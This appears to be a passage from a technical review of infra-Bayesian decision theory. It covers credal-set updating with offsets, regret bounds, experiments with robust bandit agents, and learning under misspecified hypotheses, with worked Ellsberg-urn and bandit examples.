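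One might add hypotheses that limit bad luck, such as "events unrelated to the stove cause a loss of at most c per round on average". But the average must be taken over some time span. For any fixed span, such as 100 rounds, some environments have ever longer runs of good and bad luck that make the useful hypotheses false. If the span instead grows with the agent's lifetime, the hypothesis depends on γ, which can destroy learnability. For example, an agent could test the hypothesis "the stove burns you for half your life and then turns things to gold" only by spending half its life getting burned.

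Kosoy agrees that the regret bound allows touching the stove, but doubts that a natural algorithm would do it. An algorithm like IUCB picks a plausible hypothesis and follows its best policy, so it touches the stove only if doing so is part of a best policy for some plausible hypothesis. This argument depends on which best policy the algorithm follows, because a hypothesis can have several. If nature is completely unconstrained, "choose Y after any pleasant surprise" is as good in the worst case as "always choose X", because the worst case includes no pleasant surprises.

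Kosoy has considered requiring agents to converge to policies that stay optimal when the environment is less harsh than the worst case. But two hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concludes that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out a hidden benefit. That would justify rare experiments, but it does not explain why good weather should remove the protection, which is the more troubling part of the example.

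### Why updating each distribution separately fails

An agent with one long history also has to revise its plans as observations arrive. Bayesian agents do this by conditioning on what they see. An agent with a credal set can abandon a good plan for no good reason if it conditions each distribution in the set separately, even though this seems like the natural extension of Bayesian conditioning.

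The problem arises with another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A winning bet pays $90. Before the draw, a bet on "black or yellow" has an expected payoff of $60 whatever the mix. A bet on "red or yellow" has an expected payoff of only $30 if there are no yellow balls, so a cautious agent prefers "black or yellow".

Now someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The agent may switch bets, so it is now choosing between red and black. If it conditions each distribution separately, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case expected payoff is 30 dollars for red and nothing for black, so the agent switches to red. But both bets would have paid the same on a yellow ball, so the agent had no reason to change its plan after the announcement.

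The mistake comes from combining two different worst cases. The worst case for black after the announcement is an urn with no black balls. Such an urn has 60 yellow balls, so the original bet would very probably have won on yellow, but separate conditioning ignores this compensation.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps it. If the urn has k black balls, it has 60 − k yellow ones, and the excluded yellow branch was worth 60 − k dollars in expectation. The agent records this amount as an offset and does not rescale the remaining probabilities:

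| Choice after "not yellow" | Offset | Remaining branch | Total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 − k | 30 | 90 − k | 30 |
| Black | 60 − k | k | 60 | 60 |

The agent stays with black, as it planned.

In general, the agent stores pairs (m, b), where m is a distribution multiplied by a scale factor and b is the offset. The value of a payoff f is the smallest m(f) + b over all pairs, where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m. After an observation, the agent restricts m to the histories that are still possible and adds the expected reward on the excluded histories to b. It doesn't scale m back up at this step, which also preserves evidence, because a distribution that gave the observation a probability of 1% keeps only 1% of its weight. The agent then rescales all pairs in the same way, which gives constant payoffs their proper values without affecting choices, and which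 changes nothing in the urn example.

The agent's choice depends on payoffs that it can no longer receive. If a yellow ball had paid nothing under either bet, the offset would be zero and the agent would choose red, both before and after the announcement. One could object that an agent should not care what it would have won on a ball that nobody drew. In the agent's defence, regret compares policies from the start of its life, so an agent that aims for low regret has to carry out the plan that was best at the start.

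Offsets are unnecessary in a robust decision process like the tiger example, because nature makes a separate choice in each state. One could model the urn the same way by letting nature first choose the probability of yellow, from 0 to 2/3, and then the probability of red among the other balls, from 1/3 to 1. The agent would then prefer "red or yellow" from the outset, because its worst case is 30 dollars and the alternative's is 0, and would have no reason to switch. But this model leaves out the fact that exactly 30 balls are red. An agent with a prior over several robust decision processes generally needs offsets again, because an observation affects the weights of the hypotheses as well as the state.

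### How much caution reduces exploration

Discounting also gives an exact measure of how much an agent is willing to explore. The Gittins index of an option is the sure payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the option first. Cohen and Treetanthiploet's theorem extends such indices to agents with nonlinear expectations when the options are independent.

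For example, suppose a machine pays either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, and let q be the probability that it pays. The agent tries it once and gives up if it gets 0. The index is then

q/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

With γ = 0.9, an agent that is sure q is 0.5 has an index of 0.909. A cautious agent that allows any q from 0.4 to 0.6 uses 0.4 and has an index of 0.870, so a smaller guaranteed reward is enough to make it turn down the experiment. With γ = 0.999, the two indices are 0.999 and 0.9985. A long life makes information valuable enough that caution hardly matters here. But the theorem is about planning and gives no bound on regret.

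### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It stores a finite list of the pairs described above and updates them with offsets. It handles only problems without states, so its actions do not change the situation it faces next. As a check, they gave it a single pair containing the same prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two agents made identical choices in four two-armed bandits.

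Another experiment used a bandit whose reward probabilities may change in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. Each Bayesian agent used for comparison was certain that each arm's probability was at a particular end of its range. Some of these beliefs favour arm 1, whose average reward may be only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

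They also state that this experiment does not demonstrate learning. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 paid more for thousands of rounds, which they defend as the safe response to a possible adversary. But an agent can be safe and still switch to a better arm. Over 100,000 rounds, the regret bound for Exp3 with two actions is about 530, or 0.005 per round. Exp3 would average at least 0.395 whatever nature did, and at least 0.695 if arm 1 always paid 0.7.

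In Newcomb's problem, the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions. A hypothesis that maps policies to credal sets can express this. The agent may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds 1 dollar. The closed box holds 10 dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Taking only the closed box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

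The last experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but puts the "safe" and "risky" worlds in a credal set without assigning them probabilities. The Bayesian agents in the table always pick the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is measured against an agent that knows everything about the world.

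| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, which picks actions according to a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs, hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, and that agent's catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

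The infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowers its reward in safe worlds. The regrets in the table are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. If so, a regret of 39.6 would mean that the agent took the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. It had learned which arm gave more reward but avoided it because that arm would be the dangerous one in a risky world. On these figures, avoiding the higher-reward arm is better on average only if the probability that the world is risky is above about 4%.

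Longer runs would favour the Bayesian agent even with the wrong prior. A single loss of 1,000 proves that the world is risky, so the Bayesian agent stops pulling the dangerous arm after its first catastrophe, and its expected total regret levels off at about 960. The infra-Bayesian agent never learns that a safe world is safe, because the arm it pulls behaves the same way in both kinds of world. It loses 0.4 in every round, so its total passes 960 after 2,400 rounds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

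This failure comes from putting "safe" and "risky" inside one credal set, so that the agent's benchmark is only what it could guarantee without knowing which is true. If they were separate hypotheses with prior weights, the transfer result would apply. A catastrophe in this experiment loses a lot of reward but does not end the run, so for an agent with γ close enough to 1, the later gains from testing the higher-reward arm could outweigh the loss.

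## Environments that fit none of the hypotheses

The regret bounds for robust hypotheses apply only if at least one hypothesis in the agent's class is true. All the hypotheses can be false, even if each one leaves most of the environment unspecified.

### Truth against strength

Suppose in each round the agent can either try an action that pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, or take a sure 0.5. The agent has three hypotheses about the action's chance of success. Nature varies this chance between 0.65 and 0.95. In a second scenario, nature can also lower it to 0.58.

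| Hypothesis about the chance | Maximin value | True if the chance stays between 0.65 and 0.95 | True if it also falls to 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| At least 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Exactly 0.8 every time | 0.8 | No | No |

In the first scenario two hypotheses are true, and the standard for the agent is the better of their guarantees, 0.6. "Exactly 0.8" is false even if the chance averages 0.8, because a hypothesis has to hold in every round. The chance could also stay at 0.65 forever, and then no algorithm could earn 0.8 per round.

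If the credal sets of one hypothesis contain those of another, the wider hypothesis is true whenever the narrower one is, but its maximin value is never higher. The widest hypothesis, "anything can happen", is true in every environment but guarantees only the worst possible reward, or here the sure payment.

In the second scenario, the standard drops from 0.6 to 0.5. The action is still better than the sure payment, but an agent that took the 0.5 forever would have no maximin regret. An error of only 0.02 in the hypothesis lowers the guarantee by 0.1, and even a single round at 0.58 is enough to make "at least 0.6" false.

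A finer list of hypotheses makes the fall smaller. With 101 lower bounds at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the standard is 0.65 in the first scenario and 0.58 in the second. The longer list weakens the forecasting guarantee only a little. For a failure probability of 0.01, the Robust Universal Estimator's bound on total inaccuracy rises from 6.4 to 9.9. With only two actions, the agent could also run Exp3, which earns nearly as much as the better fixed action whether or not any hypothesis is true. False hypotheses are a more serious problem when there are too many actions for Exp3.

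### What a small error costs

Suppose a hypothesis H is false, but nature's distribution for each action a always lies within Hellinger distance e of the credal set H(a). Widening every credal set by e then gives a true hypothesis. Its maximin value is lower than V(H) by at most √2·e if rewards lie between 0 and 1. To see this, take two distributions p and q at Hellinger distance D:

1. Their expected rewards differ by at most half the sum of |p(o) − q(o)| over all outcomes o.
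2. Each term |p − q| equals |√p − √q|·(√p + √q). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the square root of the sum of (√p − √q)² times the square root of the sum of (√p + √q)².
3. The sum of (√p − √q)² is 2D², and the sum of (√p + √q)² is 4 − 2D², which is at most 4. The expected rewards therefore differ by at most ½·√2·D·2 = √2·D.

An algorithm with regret R(T) relative to the widened hypothesis thus earns at least

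T·V(H) − √2·e·T − R(T).

The shortfall relative to V(H) can grow linearly with T, however well the agent learns. In the example, the Hellinger distance between a chance of 0.58 and one of 0.6 is 0.0144, which bounds the loss in value at 0.0203 per round. The actual loss is 0.02 per round. From about 7,000 rounds on, the total loss exceeds the regret bound for Exp3 with two actions. Widening also lowers the standard in every round, even if the chance falls below 0.6 only once.

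The calculation requires R(T) to be small for the widened hypotheses, but widening can make a class much harder to learn, as in ordinary linear bandits.

### Linear terms in ordinary bandit theory

In a misspecified linear bandit, each action has d known features, and its mean reward is within ε of a linear function of them. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove a regret bound of order

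√(dT·log(kT)) + εT·√d·log T

for k actions. Here too an approximation error adds a term that is linear in T, but with an extra factor of √d.

They also show that a learner cannot generally avoid this factor without trying nearly all the actions. In high dimensions, many unit vectors can be almost perpendicular to each other. With about 11,100 features, a million actions can have unit feature vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 0.1 in absolute value. Suppose one action has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. If θ is the feature vector of the rewarding action, the linear formula θ·x predicts every reward to within 0.1. But the learner sees only zeros until it finds that action, which takes about 500,000 tries on average.

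The widened robust hypothesis "each mean reward is within 0.1 of θ·x" is true here and has a maximin value of 0.9. Widening lowers the maximin value by only 0.1, but the agent may need half a million rounds to benefit from the 0.9 guarantee.

One can instead keep V(H) as the benchmark and accept a larger linear term. For a finite list of N hypotheses, the Robust Universal Estimator can run on their widened versions. The distance from a forecast to H is at most e more than its distance to the widened H, so the total inaccuracy relative to H is at most 2 ln(2N/δ) + 2Te². The proof for Estimations to Decisions then works even though H is false, because the bound on optimism holds in every environment. For large T, the loss per round is at most about 2·dec(√2·e).

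For K actions and a coefficient of order ε√K, this loss is of order e√K. For Kosoy's linear constraints, it is of order

(S⁻¹ + 1)·R·√(D_Z·D_W)·e,

up to a logarithmic factor, so the square root of a dimension appears here too. For the halfspaces on a sphere in 11 dimensions, the coefficient is at least of order ε^0.4. With e = 0.01, this power is about 0.16, so the general bound cannot rule out a loss far larger than the error itself.

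These methods also need some idea of how large the error is. The algorithm in *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), for bandits in which the agent sees some context before each choice, uses the misspecification level to decide how much to explore. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies learners that must identify good actions with a required confidence. It concludes that assuming a linear structure gives effectively no benefit without a known upper bound on the error. A robust agent can put several widths on its list, such as 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, and is then judged against the narrowest version that is true. This works well if the widened hypotheses are easy to learn, as with a short list of actions, but an agent with a million actions must still search through them.

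Regret can be linear even if the linear model is wrong about the reward of only one action. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) considers algorithms whose regret is of the best possible order, d√T, whenever the rewards are exactly linear. If there are about √T actions, such an algorithm can try some of the poor ones only a few times. If the reward of one of these rarely tried actions is then raised above all the others, the algorithm will probably miss it and lose a fixed amount in nearly every round.

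Appel and Kosoy object to linear error terms partly because these terms typically require the model to be nearly right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations tend to fail in particular regions. A robust hypothesis can leave those regions unconstrained. The hypothesis then remains true when one action is unexpectedly good, and the agent incurs no maximin regret for missing that action. The agent still forgoes the reward, so the robust hypothesis preserves the guarantee despite the error but does not increase the agent's reward.

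Linear loss is a worst case. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies conditions under which standard algorithms have sublinear regret even though the linear model is badly wrong. In the earlier example, an agent that believed "exactly 0.8" would choose correctly, because the action beats the sure 0.5 at every probability nature uses.

### Bayesian learners with the wrong models

When every model is wrong, a Bayesian learner often becomes certain of the least wrong one. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual distribution. This divergence is the average amount by which a model's logarithmic score falls short of the actual distribution's. The closest model by this measure can still lead to bad decisions.

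Suppose an action yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, but a Bayesian agent believes the probability is either 0.4 or 0.8. The agent can instead choose a sure reward of 0.75, and it sees the action's outcome in every round whichever it chooses. Each round typically multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by about 1.17, so the agent becomes more certain of 0.8 as data accumulate. It soon takes the action every time and loses an average of 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds, compared with the sure reward.

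A robust agent can add "no constraint" to the same two hypotheses. This third hypothesis is true and has a maximin value of 0.75, so an algorithm with a regret guarantee for the class must eventually earn about 0.75 per round. A Bayesian agent could fix the problem in this example by adding a hypothesis for every fixed chance from 0 to 1, but it cannot have "no constraint" as a hypothesis.

Sometimes the posterior does not settle on the closest model in any reasonable time. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated a regression problem in which the correct curve was y = 0. About half the data points lay exactly at the origin, and the rest were scattered around the curve with normal noise. All the models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The model with the correct curve had substantial prior weight, but as data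 accumulated the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves, which predicted badly. The same Bayesian method performed very well when trained only on the noisy points.

The cause is that a mixture of wrong models can predict better, by the logarithmic score, than any single one of them. Bayesian updating favors a better score even if the mixture's curve is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, slows the data's effect on the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. It learns this power from the data, and in one of their examples the power is about 0.4. They leave open how often the problem occurs in practice.

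SafeBayes keeps the false models and gives the data less weight. A robust hypothesis could instead fix the mean of y at each x and leave the noise distribution unspecified, as Kosoy's linear constraints do for outcomes in a bounded set. Unequal noise would then not make the hypothesis false, but an error in the mean would, and the agent would again have to widen its hypotheses.

There are also general results for Bayesian learners with wrong models. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy report that the best result they found, by Cosma Shalizi, requires an ergodic environment. Kosoy explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that this roughly means everything must converge to a stationary distribution. Kosoy considers this unrealistic because the interesting events in the physical world happen before such an equilibrium.

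### Whether the worst case is in the class

Critics on LessWrong, the forum where Appel and Kosoy developed much of the theory, have objected that an agent with an incomplete list of hypotheses does not know its worst case either. The environment may lie outside every credal set and leave the agent worse off than any distribution it considered would. Filan asked Kosoy a related question about how sets help, given that a Bayesian could average over a convex set and do well inside it but poorly outside.

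Kosoy answered that a set can leave part of the world unspecified, whereas any computable mixture over the set predicts all of it. In Kosoy's view, a Bayesian agent is therefore certain that the whole world is computationally simple, when it is not. A robust agent only needs the world to have some simple properties that it can exploit.

Defenders of the theory point out that the guarantee applies only if at least one hypothesis is true. adamShimi (2021) argues in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* that only a worst-case guarantee is meaningful when an agent has no probabilities for the environments in a set.

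This reply justifies using the minimum within each set, but it does not show that any useful set on the list contains the real environment. The agent can always add the hypothesis "anything can happen", which technically answers the objection, but the resulting guarantee may be of little use. Leaving it out is risky because Estimations to Decisions discards hypotheses that conflict with its forecasts, and if it discards them all, its rule no longer favours any action over another.

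The agent can notice some failures, but slowly. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, it needs about 35,000 tries to tell a chance of 0.58 from a lower bound of 0.6 with error probabilities of 0.001 in both directions. By then it has earned about 700 less than the minimum expected under the hypothesis.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no prior can include every environment. Robust hypotheses reduce this difficulty by covering many environments at once, but they do not remove it, because a hypothesis that covers more environments gives weaker guarantees.

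### Whether the agent is too cautious

The agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. This answers another objection, that worst-case planning is absurd in everyday life because nobody plans the day around the possibility of having a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent can have a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, learn that the limit holds, and plan accordingly.

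This also applies to vague hunches. Suppose an agent suspects that a stream of bits contains slightly more ones than zeros, and it can bet 1 dollar on a one at even odds in each round. Under the hypothesis "no constraint", the best policy is never to bet, with a value of 0. Under "each bit is 1 with probability at least 0.55", the best policy is always to bet, with a value of 10 cents per round. The agent can run Exp3 on these two policies, so that it tries betting and stops if the bets go badly. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected loss is at most about 333 dollars even if an adversary chooses the bits. If the hunch is right, it can expect to win at least 667 dollars.

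The reply works only for regularities that some hypothesis captures or that a method such as Exp3 can find without one. Diffractor and Vanessa note that an agent does better than its guarantee when it has no real adversary. This holds for the policy it follows, but another policy might have done much better, as with the agent that takes the sure 0.5 forever.

Economists have looked for intermediate degrees of caution. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) separates an agent's aversion to not knowing which of its models is right from its fear that none of them is. One way to express that fear is to let the agent consider every distribution, add a penalty to the expected reward that grows with the distribution's distance from the nearest model, and value the action at the lowest total. If the nearest model gives a 0.6 chance of a reward of 1 and no reward otherwise, and the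 penalty is 6 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the action's value is about 0.58. The agent then allows for a small error without treating every conceivable disaster as equally plausible. But someone still has to choose the penalty's weight, and the rule by itself gives no bound on regret.
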